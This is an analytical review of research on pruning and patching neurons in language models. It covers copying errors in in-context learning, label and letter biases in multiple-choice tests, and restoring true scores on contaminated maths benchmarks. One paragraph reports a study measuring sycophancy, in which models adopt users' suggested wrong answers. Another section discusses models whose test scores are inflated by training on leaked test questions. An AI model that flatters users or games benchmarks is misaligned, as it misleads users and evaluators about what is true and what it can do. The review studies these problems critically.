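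Ali and colleagues also used ICLEval, a benchmark that tests exact copying from the prompt and the learning of rules from examples. They ran it on three larger models from Meta:

| ICLEval category | Llama 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from unstructured text | 87% → 91% | 89% → 90% | 57% → 59% |
| Copying from structured text | 33% → 38% | 45% → 47% | 87% → 89% |
| Format rules | 68% → 70% | 61% → 64% | 69% → 71% |
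| Order rules | 54% → 58% | 63% → 65% | 94% → 94% |
| Statistics rules | 27% → 35% | 32% → 35% | 61% → 64% |
| List-mapping rules | 42% → 47% | 45% → 48% | 63% → 65% |

The average gain fell from 4.7 points in the oldest model to 1.8 in the newest. Accuracy also rose on the copying categories, so pruning did not damage the ability to copy when the task calls for it. A test of retrieving facts from long texts supports this, as the average score of Llama 3.1 Instruct fell only from 98.4% to 98.2%.

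The effects on general ability were mostly small. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama 3 8B's scores in four subject groups changed by at most 0.3 points. Scores for the GPT-2, Bloom and OPT models also changed little, but they were already around 25%, which is what guessing would give, so they had little room to fall. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by less than 1.5% in nine of ten models, but by 12% in Llama 3 8B, from 5.18 to 5.82. Ali and colleagues describe the loss in general ability as minimal, which seems too generous for Llama 3 8B, the newest model in the comparison.

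### Are they really copying neurons?

Higher accuracy doesn't prove that the pruned neurons caused copying. One reason for doubt is that a wrong answer can match an example answer by chance. When the models counted vowels with two examples, copying errors made up between 38% and 78% of all errors. If a share $c$ of the errors came from real copying and the rest were spread evenly over the seven wrong numbers, the observed share would be

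$$c + (1-c)\times\tfrac{2}{7}$$

For OPT-1.3B, the observed share is 37.8%, which gives $c \approx 0.13$, so only about a third of its apparent copying errors would be real. For GPT-2 Small, about 70% would be real. Chance matches may be even more common than this estimate implies, since some vowel counts are much more frequent than others.

Results on other tasks largely settle this doubt. If the examples include "go → going" and the model answers "going" for "run", chance is not a plausible explanation. Ali and colleagues examined errors on verb forms, plurals and lower-case letters in three small models, and found that most were copying errors and that pruning reduced them. They also searched for neurons to prune using antonyms instead of vowel counting. Pruning these neurons still helped on linguistic tasks, but less. With four examples in the prompt, OPT-1.3B gained 2 points, compared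 with 9 when the neurons were found by vowel counting.

Copying matters less in a stronger model. When Llama 3 8B had to count the objects in a sentence, copying accounted for 10% of its errors with one example in the prompt and 24% with four. Pruning lowered these shares to 4% and 15%. Eliminating every copying error would therefore still leave at least three quarters of the model's errors.

Two examples may also fail to determine the rule. In the prompt that pairs "Dolphin" with 2 and "Beautiful" with 5 before giving "Octopus", a reader might infer that animals get a 2 and adjectives get a 5, or that seven-letter words get a 2. Both rules fit the examples and give 2 for "Octopus", which the study counts as a copying error. Some of the neurons it found might therefore help the model infer a different rule.

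To address this, Ali and colleagues put a description of the task before the examples, such as an instruction to convert verbs to the gerund. With four examples and a description, pruning raised GPT-2 Small's average on four linguistic tasks from 41% to 50%. The description alone had raised it by only 4 points, so this model may barely have understood the instruction. Llama 3 8B is a better test, but it already scored 90% with four examples, and pruning didn't change that. With one example, pruning raised its score from 70% to 73%. These results suggest that ambiguity in the test tasks is not the main reason for the gains. The vowel-counting prompts are still ambiguous, but stating the rule there as well would easily fix that.

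Because the score uses absolute values, it can also give the same score to a neuron that encourages copying and one that discourages it. Suppose the model gives the copied answer a probability of 0.5, the correct answer 0.3 and the other example answer 0.1. The gaps from the correct answer are 0.2 and −0.2, so their absolute values add up to 0.4. If neuron A encourages copying by raising the copied answer from 0.45 to 0.5, the sum without it is 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.35, so it scores 0.05. If neuron B discourages copying by lowering the other example answer from 0.15 to 0.1, the sum without it is 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35, so it also scores 0.05.

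The fall in copying errors shows that the pruned neurons collectively promote copying, even if some individual neurons do not. The random-neuron control mostly supports this. Given one example, OPT-350M's accuracy at converting letters to capitals went from 24% to 51% after targeted pruning and to 23% after random pruning. In GPT-2 Small, however, targeted pruning raised accuracy on the same task from 24% to 53%, and random pruning raised it to 34%, about a third of the gain from targeted pruning.

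The same comparison tested two choices in the scoring method. Without rescaling the scores on each neuron, OPT-350M reached only 37% on capital letters, so rescaling helps in practice even though it discards the size of the effect. Scoring neurons by their effect on the model's most probable answer, similar to what Ali and colleagues later did for multiple-choice tests, gave 30%. (The antonym results labelled Bloom-560M in this comparison are identical to those for Bloom-1.1B elsewhere in the paper, so one label is probably wrong.)

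Results on SST-2, a set of positive and negative film reviews, show that pruning doesn't just make a model avoid every answer in its prompt. If a prompt has examples of both labels, the correct one must be among them. On two-example prompts with one of each, Llama 2 7B scored 88.1% without pruning and a reported 89.8% with it. A model that avoided the labels would have failed almost completely. But this test can't show that copying fell, because with both labels in the prompt, every wrong label counts as a copying error.

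### What task vectors add

Ali and colleagues suggest that pruning helps models recognise the task. Their evidence comes from task vectors, which Hendel, Geva and Globerson introduced in 2023. A researcher runs the model on a prompt with examples, such as singular nouns with their plurals, and saves the residual stream at the last token in one layer. The researcher then gives the model a new noun without examples and inserts the saved vector in the same place. If the model responds with the plural, the vector must have carried information about the task.

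Vectors from pruned models led to higher accuracy than vectors from the original models on plurals and capitals in OPT-2.7B and Bloom-560M. This extends the earlier results to a setting where the second prompt has no example answers to copy. But the saved vector can contain information about the example answers in the first prompt. Pruning might have removed that information or improved the model's grasp of the rule, and accuracy alone doesn't show which happened.

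It is also unclear which stage of the calculation improved. In OPT-2.7B the pruned neurons are in layer 19, so if the vector was saved from an earlier layer, pruning cannot have changed it and any improvement must have arisen later. Putting vectors from the pruned model into the original one, and the reverse, would help to settle this. Even then, the result would be evidence about whether the model recognises a task, which it can do without carrying out the steps correctly.

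### Repetition neurons and induction heads

Models also copy when they get stuck repeating a phrase. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) studies two kinds of component behind this, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Repetition neurons become more active once the model starts repeating itself. The researchers found them by comparing average activations over the 30 tokens before and after the start of repetition in 1,000 generated texts. Induction heads are attention heads that attend to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which helps the model continue a repeated sequence.

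Doan and colleagues tested how repetition neurons and induction heads contribute to in-context learning, using five tasks in which the model labels a sequence "Foo" if it has a pattern, such as XHXH, and "Bar" if it doesn't. They gave the model ten examples in each prompt and measured recall, the share of each class that it labels correctly. Zeroing 250 repetition neurons in the middle layers lowered recall on patterned sequences by 2 to 7 points, while zeroing 250 in the last fifth of the network lowered it by 38 to 68 points. Removing the 31 attention heads with the strongest induction behaviour, out of 1,024, lowered it by 53 to 77 points. Removing both the late neurons and these heads lowered recall by more than 90 points on three of the five tasks. Removing random neurons and heads made almost no difference.

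Recall on sequences without a pattern often rose, which Doan and colleagues interpret as a better ability to tell these sequences apart. But a model that always answers "Bar" would also get all of them right. Removing the induction heads lowered recall on the XHXH task by 76.7 points for patterned sequences and raised it by 14.5 for the others. Accuracy over equal numbers of both therefore fell by about 31 points, and the model mostly lost its ability to distinguish them.

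Zeroing the late neurons reduced repetition in generated text by up to 40%, but it can also hurt translation. Without examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B lost 6 to 12 points of BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Zeroing the middle neurons is a better tradeoff, since it also reduced repetition but lowered BLEU by less than one point. In other models, zeroing the late neurons did not hurt translation. It raised the same scores by 0.7 to 2.9 points in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B and hardly changed them in Llama 2 13B.

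Suppression helped models learn from examples in one study and badly damaged this ability in the other. The tasks explain much of the difference. In the vowel prompts, copying an example answer is always wrong. In the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks, the correct answer is always one of the example answers, and the model has to look back at the prompt to see which label goes with which kind of sequence. Ali and colleagues also chose their layer and percentage by accuracy, which discards harmful settings, while Doan and colleagues chose neurons by activity alone. Neither study checked whether the two sets of neurons overlap.

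### Newer models

Most of the models in the copying study date from 2019 to 2023, and none has more than 8 billion parameters. The newest are Llama 3 and 3.1, from 2024. The gains may therefore be weak evidence about current models, which are far better at learning from examples. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, does not seem to remove the effect. With four examples, pruning raised an instruction-tuned OPT-1.3B from 55% to 64% on linguistic tasks, and the ordinary version from 55% to 62%.

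Related evidence from newer models concerns individual weights instead of whole neurons. In *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that matter for mathematics and set them to zero, expecting accuracy to fall. In Qwen3 4B, zeroing a tiny set of them clearly raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems in English. When they read the outputs, they found that the model mainly formatted its answers better and followed the examples in the prompt more closely. Pruning helped here because the model imitated its examples more, so a gain in accuracy doesn't show that a model copies less or reasons better.

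Current models still adopt wrong answers from their prompts, at least when someone vouches for those answers. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) added suggested answers to factual questions, half of them correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 adopted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98%, so the model that gave in to users less often also ignored good information more often. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, Shapira and colleagues zeroed a small set of weights that support giving in to the user, which also made the models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. Anyone who prunes copying neurons in a newer model should check for the same side effect.

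## Pruning influential neurons to raise multiple-choice accuracy

In their 2025 study of multiple-choice tests, Ali and colleagues prune the neurons that contribute most to a model's top answer and check whether accuracy rises. They don't specify a shortcut in advance, whereas the copying study began with a known one, repeating an answer from the prompt. Pruning usually removes the least important parts of a model to make it smaller. Ali and colleagues instead target highly influential neurons because they suspect that some have learned patterns that work on one dataset but fail on another, and that a model without these neurons has to rely on more general methods.

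### The method and the gains

For each task, Ali and colleagues draw ten random examples from the training data and average each neuron's integrated-gradients score over them. Then they prune the highest-scoring neurons in one layer at a time, at rates from 5% to 40%, and keep the layer and rate that give the best accuracy. In Llama 3.1 8B, 40% of a layer is about 5,700 neurons, or just over 1% of the model's neurons.

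The table shows test accuracy before and after pruning for three instruction-tuned models. In XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In SST2 and SST5, it classifies the sentiment of film reviews, with two and five labels respectively. BoolQ has yes/no questions about a passage, and in Balanced COPA the model chooses the more plausible of two causes or effects.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2.5 7B |
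|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 59.34% → 61.03% | 66.68% → 69.64% | 65.66% → 70.45% |
| MMLU | 63.54% → 66.78% | 60.66% → 62.69% | 70.17% → 74.59% |
| SST2 | 88.87% → 92.14% | 87.95% → 92.43% | 87.61% → 90.36% |
| SST5 | 48.83% → 50.70% | 45.74% → 48.23% | 42.53% → 52.85% |
| BoolQ | 75.19% → 82.35% | 86.14% → 87.65% | 82.04% → 84.43% |
| Balanced COPA | 88.80% → 95.20% | 93.20% → 95.40% | 96.80% → 97.40% |

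Accuracy rose in all 18 cases, by an average of 3.9 points for Llama, 2.6 for Mistral and 4.2 for Qwen. The older Llama 2 7B Chat also improved on all five tasks it was given, though it stayed well behind a version fine-tuned on the full training data. On BoolQ, for example, pruning raised its accuracy from 70.5% to 78.1%, while fine-tuning raised it to 88.8%.

Pruning doesn't seem to help when a model does no better than guessing. On translated versions of COPA, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, Llama 2 started at 61.2% in Italian and 62.8% in Chinese, and pruning raised both by about 6 points. In Swahili, Tamil and Thai, it started at around 50% and gained at most 0.6 points.

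Random pruning changed the accuracy of the three newer models by at most 0.04 points on any task, so it is a weak control here.

The gains don't depend much on which examples the researchers draw. With five different random draws of ten examples, Llama 3.1's accuracy on BoolQ averaged 82.93%, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points. With draws of 100 examples, the average was 82.43% and the standard deviation only 0.02 points. One of the 3,270 test questions is worth 0.03 points, so the five pruned models must have had almost identical scores. This could be because most BoolQ questions share a shortcut, or because the pruned neurons respond to the wording of the prompt, which is the same for every question.

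Scoring is also fast, taking 3.7 to 4.7 seconds per example, or under a minute for ten. This excludes the search over layers and rates. The formula changes one neuron at a time, but Llama 3.1 has 458,752 neurons, too many to process separately in 4.7 seconds, so the code must change many of them together.

When Ali and colleagues scored and pruned the up weights, Llama 3.1 reached 81.84% on BoolQ, slightly below the 82.35% it reached with the gate weights. They suggest that dataset-specific behavior may depend mainly on the gate. But zeroing either set of weights switches the neuron off completely, so the difference can only come from which neurons were selected for pruning.

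### Choosing a setting with ten examples

Ali and colleagues present the method as needing no labelled data. Computing the scores requires no labels, but they choose the layer and rate by accuracy, which requires the correct answers to the ten examples.

The descriptions of this search don't quite agree. The rates stop at 40% in the text but go up to 50% in the algorithm, which raises the number of settings for a 32-layer model from 256 to 320. The search uses a separate validation set according to the method section, but reuses the ten scoring examples according to the introduction and an appendix.

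Ten examples are far too few to rank so many settings. Llama 2 answers 88.6% of SST2 correctly without pruning. A setting that changed nothing would get ten random examples all right with probability $0.886^{10} \approx 0.30$, compared with 0.51 for a setting that raised accuracy to 93.5%. A perfect score is only 1.7 times as likely for the better setting. The published algorithm also has no rule for breaking ties between settings.

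The search still worked well. On SST2, the unpruned Llama 2 got two of the ten examples wrong, and pruning layer 10 corrected both. Pruning that layer also gave the lowest test error of any layer, 6.46%, down from 11.13% without pruning. One likely reason is that many settings improve accuracy. When Ali and colleagues varied the pruning rate for Llama 3.1 on BoolQ, every rate they tried from 10% to 35% gave accuracy above 80%. It is more surprising that the search found the best layer, and similar plots for other tasks would show how much of that was luck.

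Accuracy after pruning also depends on whether the unpruned model answers the ten examples correctly. For Llama 3.1 on BoolQ, test accuracy was 85.25% with examples the model got right and 79.81% with examples it got wrong. On SST2, the wrongly answered examples led to 87.50%, which is worse than not pruning. Ali and colleagues suggest that confident correct answers reveal the neurons behind systematic shortcuts, whereas errors have many different causes.

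A simpler explanation is that the same examples are also used to choose the layer and pruning rate. If the model initially gets all ten examples wrong, the search favors whichever setting changes the most answers. On a task with two labels, a setting that reversed every answer would get a perfect score. If the model initially gets all ten right, the search can only reject settings that introduce errors. One could test this explanation by scoring neurons on either type of example but always choosing the layer and rate on the same mixed set.

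The result for correctly answered examples is odd for a different reason. The unpruned model already gets all ten right, so accuracy on these examples can't show that any pruning setting is an improvement. Yet test accuracy on BoolQ rose by 10 points. Either pruning high-scoring neurons helps in a large share of the settings, or something other than accuracy guided the choice among tied settings.

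### A preference for certain labels

If a model says "yes" too often, many settings could help, since each might remove part of the push towards "yes". The scoring method would tend to find the neurons responsible because it averages each neuron's contribution to the top answer. A neuron that pushes up the model's most common label on every question therefore gets a high score.

Correcting such a preference can raise accuracy a lot. Suppose a model says "yes" whenever logit("yes") − logit("no") is above zero. This margin averages 1.75 when the right answer is "yes" and −0.10 when it is "no", and is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The model then gets 96% of the "yes" questions and 54% of the "no" questions right, or 75% overall if they are equally common. Removing neurons that add 0.825 to every margin changes the averages to 0.925 and −0.925, so the model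 gets 82% of both types right. This matches Llama 3.1's gain on BoolQ, but the model is no better at telling the two types of question apart.

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *UniBias*, looked for neurons that give this kind of constant push. A neuron counts as biased if its output vector strongly affects the label logits, favours some labels over others, and has nearly the same activation on every input. They measure the last property by

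$$\text{CV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of } a_j}{\text{mean of } a_j}$$

Activations of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 on three reviews give a CV of 0.04, so the neuron pushes towards its label whatever the review says. Activations of 0, 2 and 4 give 0.82, so that neuron may be responding to the content. (As printed, their formula for favouring some labels adds up each label's deviation from the average, which always gives zero. The code presumably uses absolute or squared deviations.)

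They set the thresholds for these properties by making the average label logits as even as possible, without looking at accuracy, which makes their gains easier to interpret. With one example per label in the prompt, suppressing the biased neurons raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on SST2 from 87.2% to 94.2%. Ali and colleagues raised the chat version's accuracy from 88.6% to 93.5%. The prompts differ, but label preference alone could plausibly account for the whole gain on this task.

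On MMLU, where the labels are letters, suppressing biased neurons raised accuracy only from 41.7% to 42.6%. Suppressing attention heads as well brought it to 44.8%, and the heads accounted for most of the improvement. Ali and colleagues achieved a larger gain by pruning neurons alone, from 44.9% to 49.7%.

Models are biased towards certain answer letters. Because "A" normally labels the first option, a bias towards "A" could come from the letter or the position. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested the two separately. Shuffling the letters, so that "B" could label an option in any position, hardly changed the bias. Removing the letters and asking for the text of the answer reduced it notably, so the letters themselves were a main cause. Choi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning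 and Auxiliary Options*, pruned weights that contribute to such biases, and report higher accuracy and less bias in three models.

The best evidence on how much accuracy this preference costs comes from Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*. They tested 41 models, including the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models in the table above, and asked every question once for each rotation of its options. They then split the unevenness of a model's letter choices into two factors:

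$$\text{unevenness} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{skew}$$

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's chosen option changes when the options are reordered. The skew measures how unevenly its answers to those questions are spread across the option letters. Overall unevenness is the product of the two, so a model that flips on 40% of questions with a skew of 0.05 has the same overall unevenness, 0.02, as one that flips on 10% with a skew of 0.2.

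Estimating each model's letter preference and dividing it out reduced the skew but barely changed the flip rate. Before this correction, moving the correct answer from the worst letter to the best raised accuracy by 16.7 points on average. Afterward, it raised accuracy by 9.6 points. The correction improved overall accuracy by only 0.5 points on average. On MMLU, pruning raised Llama 3.1's accuracy by 3.2 points and Qwen2.5's by 4.4. If the 0.5-point average applies to these two models, their preference for certain letters is too small to explain the gains from pruning.

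Ok and colleagues gained more accuracy, 2.8 points, by combining the probabilities from each order with those from its reverse. This made answers more stable, but it also raised by 6.2 points the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order. Pruning could likewise make a model more consistent without improving its accuracy as much.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) gives evidence that letter preference is not the only way the format can cause errors. The study used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, to find out when the model's choice becomes detectable. The position of the chosen option was detectable right after the model had read the last option, but the letter only later. A model can therefore pick the right option and still output the wrong letter. Pruning might reduce such errors and raise MMLU scores without improving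 the model's knowledge or reasoning.

Whether a format habit counts as a shortcut depends partly on how "shortcut" is defined. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) reports that Qwen and Llama models trained on questions with two options favoured "A" and "B" when later given ten options, while models trained on ten options spread their answers almost evenly. The preference for early letters comes from training on one format and misleads the model on another, so it resembles what Ali and colleagues set out to remove. But removing it would not show that the model now follows the steps a question requires.

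Instead of pruning, one could add a constant to each label's logit, choosing the constants on the same ten examples, and measure how much of the gain this reproduces. Accuracy broken down by correct label and by rotation of the options would show where the rest of the gain comes from, but Ali and colleagues report only overall accuracy. They also don't identify a cue that the pruned neurons respond to, so nobody can check whether the pruned models do better when that cue is misleading.

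### Good and bad neurons

Instead of scoring neurons by the model's top answer, right or wrong, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, score them by the correct one. (This is not the team behind the car-wash questions.) If $z_A$ to $z_D$ are the logits of the four letters and $c$ is the correct one, they apply integrated gradients to

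$$P(c) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B} + e^{z_C} + e^{z_D}}$$

A "good" neuron raises the correct answer's probability among the four options, and a "bad" neuron lowers it. A neuron that raises all four logits equally scores zero, but such neurons can rank highest under other scoring methods. With an older method that uses the correct answer's probability among all tokens, silencing the top neurons lowered the probability of all four options on 272 of 300 questions. The top logit used by Ali and colleagues also comes from the whole vocabulary, so their scores may pick out neurons of this type.

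To reduce the influence of lucky guesses, Li and colleagues make three versions of each question with the options in different orders. They add up a neuron's scores over the three versions, so a neuron that always pushes towards "A" gains little if the correct answer changes position. They also count a question as understood only if the model gets at least two of the three versions right. Random guessing would achieve this 16% of the time, compared with 25% for a single question.

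The researchers used five examples per task to find 100 good and 100 bad neurons. To improve performance, they doubled the activations of good neurons and set those of bad neurons to zero, changing 100 neurons in total. The tasks were naming the type of an entity (such as person or place), dividing a sentence into phrases, judging sentiment and answering commonsense questions. They tested Llama 2 7B on 100 questions per task, chosen so that it understood exactly 50 beforehand. The table shows how many it understood afterwards.

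| Task | Bad neurons silenced | Good neurons doubled | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity types | 63 | 73 | 73 |
| Phrases | no gain | 52 | 52 |
| Sentiment | 73 | 72 | 73 |
| Commonsense | 61 | 62 | 64 |

Silencing 100 of about 352,000 neurons had a large effect on three of the four tasks, while changing 100 random neurons had almost none. The effect was much weaker in Llama 2 13B, where silencing bad neurons increased the number of understood questions by about two per hundred on average.

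Li and colleagues conclude that performance depends on good and bad neurons jointly, because the best mix beat either group alone. But they reported the best of 11 mixes, ranging from all bad to all good, so it could hardly do worse than either group alone. In three of the four rows above, it does no better than one of the two groups. They also seem to have picked the mix using the test questions, which would make the reported gains somewhat too high.

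The options were shuffled, so a preference for certain letters is a less likely explanation here than in the earlier study, but a preference for certain answers is still possible. The sentiment questions have only three real labels, so the researchers added "not sure" as a fourth option, which is never correct. Silencing neurons that favour "not sure" would raise accuracy without improving the model's understanding of the reviews. More generally, a neuron counts as "bad" if it lowers the probability of the correct answer on five examples, whether or not it does so through a shortcut.

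### Effects on other tasks

Ali and colleagues run a new search for every task and never test a model pruned for one task on another, so they don't show whether pruning a model for BoolQ makes it worse at MMLU. They also draw the ten examples and the test questions from the same dataset. Their results therefore show that pruning can adapt a model to a dataset, but they don't establish the better generalisation that the paper claims.

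Li and colleagues made this kind of comparison in Llama 2 7B, though they doubled good neurons as well as silencing bad ones. Changing the neurons specific to commonsense questions raised the number of commonsense questions the model understood from 50 to 64, but lowered the number of sentiment questions it understood from 50 to 41. Changing the sentiment neurons raised sentiment from 50 to 65 and lowered commonsense from 50 to 47. Neurons that hinder one task can evidently help with another.

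Some neurons appeared in the good or bad sets of more than one task, and changing 100 of these improved accuracy on all four tasks. These neurons may support abilities that all the tasks need, or they may equally well handle the format, since every task used the same layout with four lettered options and a worked example.

Results for attention heads are similar. Zhou and colleagues removed the same eight heads, which their method had often flagged as biased, on six different tasks. This raised Llama 2 7B's average accuracy from 70.8% to 74.0%, compared with 74.8% when they searched for heads separately for each task. Pruning one set of heads can therefore remove a label preference across several tasks. Social bias seems to be less general. *Breaking Down Bias* (2025) reports that pruning neurons reduced it most when the neurons were chosen for the specific context, and that there was no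 universal "bias neuron".

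## Suppressing memorised answers to leaked test questions

The pruning experiments so far aimed to raise accuracy. With leaked test questions, the aim is to lower it, in principle to the level the model would reach on equally hard questions it has never seen.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, is hard to rule out because training data are vast and mostly secret. The usual remedy is to write new test questions, which is expensive and works only until those leak too. Zhu and colleagues instead keep the old test and suppress shortcut neurons while the model answers it.

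### Contaminating models on purpose

Zhu and colleagues needed models whose contamination they knew, so they fine-tuned copies of two base models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B v0.2, on 25,000 examples. Many of the examples came from OpenOrca, a collection of general instructions with answers. For the contaminated copies, the researchers mixed in 657 questions with their answers, about half of the GSM8K test set. Some copies trained on these questions once and others five times. Further copies trained on GPT-4's paraphrases of the questions and answers.

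The clean copies were trained on OpenOrca alone, or on OpenOrca mixed with MATH (a set of harder problems), a paraphrased version of MATH, or GSM8K's own training set. Developers are allowed to train on GSM8K's training set, so the copy that used it still counts as clean.

The researchers used the two scores described earlier to locate shortcut neurons. The comparative score applies to single neurons, and the causal score applies to groups of 512 adjacent neurons patched from the base model.

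The results for Llama 2 illustrate the causal score. Patching the final set of neurons lowered the accuracy of the copy that had trained on the test questions five times from 80.0% to 30.2%. It lowered the accuracy of the clean copy trained on MATH from 19.5% to 19.0%. For this pair of models, the score is

$$C = (0.800 - 0.302) + 1 - (0.195 - 0.190) = 1.493$$

The formula has no target accuracy, so lowering the contaminated copy's accuracy to the base model's 18.5% would have given an even higher score of 1.61.

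Zhu and colleagues chose how many neurons to patch by gradually increasing the number. With about 5,000 patched, the contaminated copy's accuracy had fallen roughly to that of the clean copy, which had hardly changed. Beyond 20,000, the accuracy of both copies declined. The researchers settled on 5,000, which is 1.4% of the neurons in Llama 2 and 1.1% of those in Mistral. That number is not a multiple of 512, and they don't explain how the group scores and individual scores combine into one ranking. They plot a random-neuron control alongside these results but give no numbers for it.

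### Accuracy before and after patching

The table shows accuracy on the 657 leaked GSM8K questions before and after patching. The last column is from a later test on Llama 3 8B Instruct, for which the researchers had to find a new set of neurons.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 18.5% | 40.0% | 61.0% |
| Test questions, once | 40.5% → 27.0% | 58.5% → 42.0% | 77.9% → 65.6% |
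| Test questions, five times | 80.0% → 30.2% | 88.7% → 45.6% | 90.0% → 67.9% |
| Paraphrased test questions, once | 33.4% → 20.5% | 48.6% → 41.5% | 71.1% → 62.6% |
| Paraphrased test questions, five times | 46.5% → 26.8% | 56.1% → 43.3% | 74.3% → 63.8% |
| General instructions only | 20.2% → 21.5% | 42.5% → 43.0% | 58.9% → 61.3% |
| MATH | 19.5% → 19.0% | 39.5% → 38.2% | 59.4% → 59.5% |
| Paraphrased MATH | 20.3% → 20.5% | 41.3% → 42.0% | 60.6% → 59.8% |
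| GSM8K training set | 35.0% → 28.5% | 49.6% → 45.3% | 66.2% → 61.6% |

Patching removed most of the advantage in every contaminated copy, including those trained only on paraphrases. Accuracy changed by at most 2.4 points in the copies trained on general instructions or MATH. Chance could produce a change of about that size, since an accuracy near 20% on 657 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

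Patching the neurons located with GSM8K also lowers scores on other leaked maths tests. Zhu and colleagues contaminated new copies of Llama 2 with MAWPS, a set of elementary maths problems, and patched the same neurons. The score of the copy trained on MAWPS five times fell from 83.2% to 38.5%, while the base model scored 29.1%. In the same test with MATH, the heavily contaminated copy's score fell from 29.6% to 12.8%, while the base model scored 8.5%. These neurons therefore do more than store the answers to particular GSM8K questions. They may help the model recall worked solutions in general, or they may simply change a lot whenever the model is fine-tuned on a small set of maths problems.

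Results are less clear on a test outside maths. The team behind KIEval, an interactive test for language models, had released two versions of Llama 2 7B contaminated with ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Zhu and colleagues located new neurons for this test and patched them. The version contaminated through fine-tuning fell from 69.8% to 53.8%, and the version contaminated through further pretraining fell from 76.8% to 59.3%. A normal fine-tuned version rose from 52.8% to 55.7%, and Llama 2 7B Chat rose from 57.8% to 61.2%. After patching, the version contaminated through further pretraining still scored higher than the normal fine-tuned one, although it ranks last of the four on KIEval.

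### Does patching restore a model's true ability?

Activations from the base model can undo real learning as well as memorisation, which weakens Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that patching restores true ability. Tests on most of the clean copies can't detect this damage, because the copies trained on general instructions or MATH scored within 2.5 points of their base model on GSM8K before patching and so had almost no gains to undo.

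The copy trained on the GSM8K training set is a better test because training had raised its accuracy a lot without showing it the test questions. Patching lowered the Llama 2 copy's accuracy from 35.0% to 28.5%. The researchers attribute this drop to an "input shortcut", meaning that the copy had adapted to the format of GSM8K without improving at maths to the same degree.

As their reference test, they ran all the copies on problems from OpenMathInstruct-2, a newer maths dataset from NVIDIA that they treat as uncontaminated. This allows a rough check of whether patching removes only a format shortcut. If it does, the improvement that remains on GSM8K should be about as large as the improvement on the reference test. The table shows how many points each copy gained over its base model by training on the GSM8K training set.

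| Model | Gain on GSM8K, unpatched | Gain on GSM8K, patched | Gain on reference test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16.5 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.6 | 5.3 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

For Llama 2 and Llama 3, patching brings the gain closer to the reference gain, which supports the format explanation. For Mistral, the unpatched gain was already slightly smaller than the reference gain, and patching cut it by almost half, which looks like a loss of real learning. Points on different tests aren't exactly equivalent, so none of these comparisons is conclusive.

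Other results suggest that much real learning survives patching. Training a copy of Llama 2 on SVAMP, another set of maths word problems, raised its accuracy on MAWPS from the base model's 29.1% to 37.8%, and after patching it still scored 37.0%. The copy trained on the GSM8K training set improved on MAWPS after patching, from 39.9% to 45.2%, although it lost 6.5 points on GSM8K. On MMLU, no copy of Llama 2 changed by more than 1.7 points.

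The MAWPS scores are noisy, though. Before patching, the copy trained only on general instructions scores 23.2% in one comparison and 32.0% in another. Some variation is expected because the models sample each token at random according to its probability, but 8.8 points is a large difference for what should be the same model. A change of 5 points on MAWPS is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

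A much better test would use the half of the GSM8K test set that the contaminated copies had not trained on. Its questions are of the same kind, so the copies' accuracy on them without patching is almost exactly the true ability that patching should recover. If the copy that fell from 80.0% to 30.2% also scored about 30% on the unseen half, the correction would be right, whereas a score of 40% would mean that patching had removed 10 points of real ability. Zhu and colleagues don't report this comparison, which would need no other benchmark and no new training.

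### Correcting the scores of public models

Zhu and colleagues also patched 19 public models built on Llama 2 or Mistral, all from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The developers had not deliberately contaminated these models, so nobody knows which were trained on the GSM8K test questions. The researchers used the maths part of MixEval, a benchmark designed to resemble what real users ask, as a reference.

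Patching lowered llamaRAGdrama's GSM8K score from 45.2% to 21.7%, much closer to its reference score of 15.5%. It lowered the score of Fewshot-Metamath-OrcaVicuna-Mistral too much, from 66.4% to 50.1%. That model's reference score is 57.5%, so its score went from 8.9 points too high to 7.4 points too low.

Zhu and colleagues support their claim with a rank correlation above 0.95 between patched scores and the MixEval reference. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. For the 19 public models, the correlation is 0.92 before patching and 0.97 after. It is already high before patching because the models differ so much in ability that even a contaminated test puts most of them in about the right order. Without llamaRAGdrama, the correlation is 0.96 both before and after patching, so the entire improvement comes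 from that one model.

Patching reduced the average gap between a model's GSM8K score and its reference score from 6.3 to 3.2 points, or from 5.0 to 3.1 points excluding llamaRAGdrama. This is better evidence for the method than the rank correlation, as long as the two tests are about equally hard.

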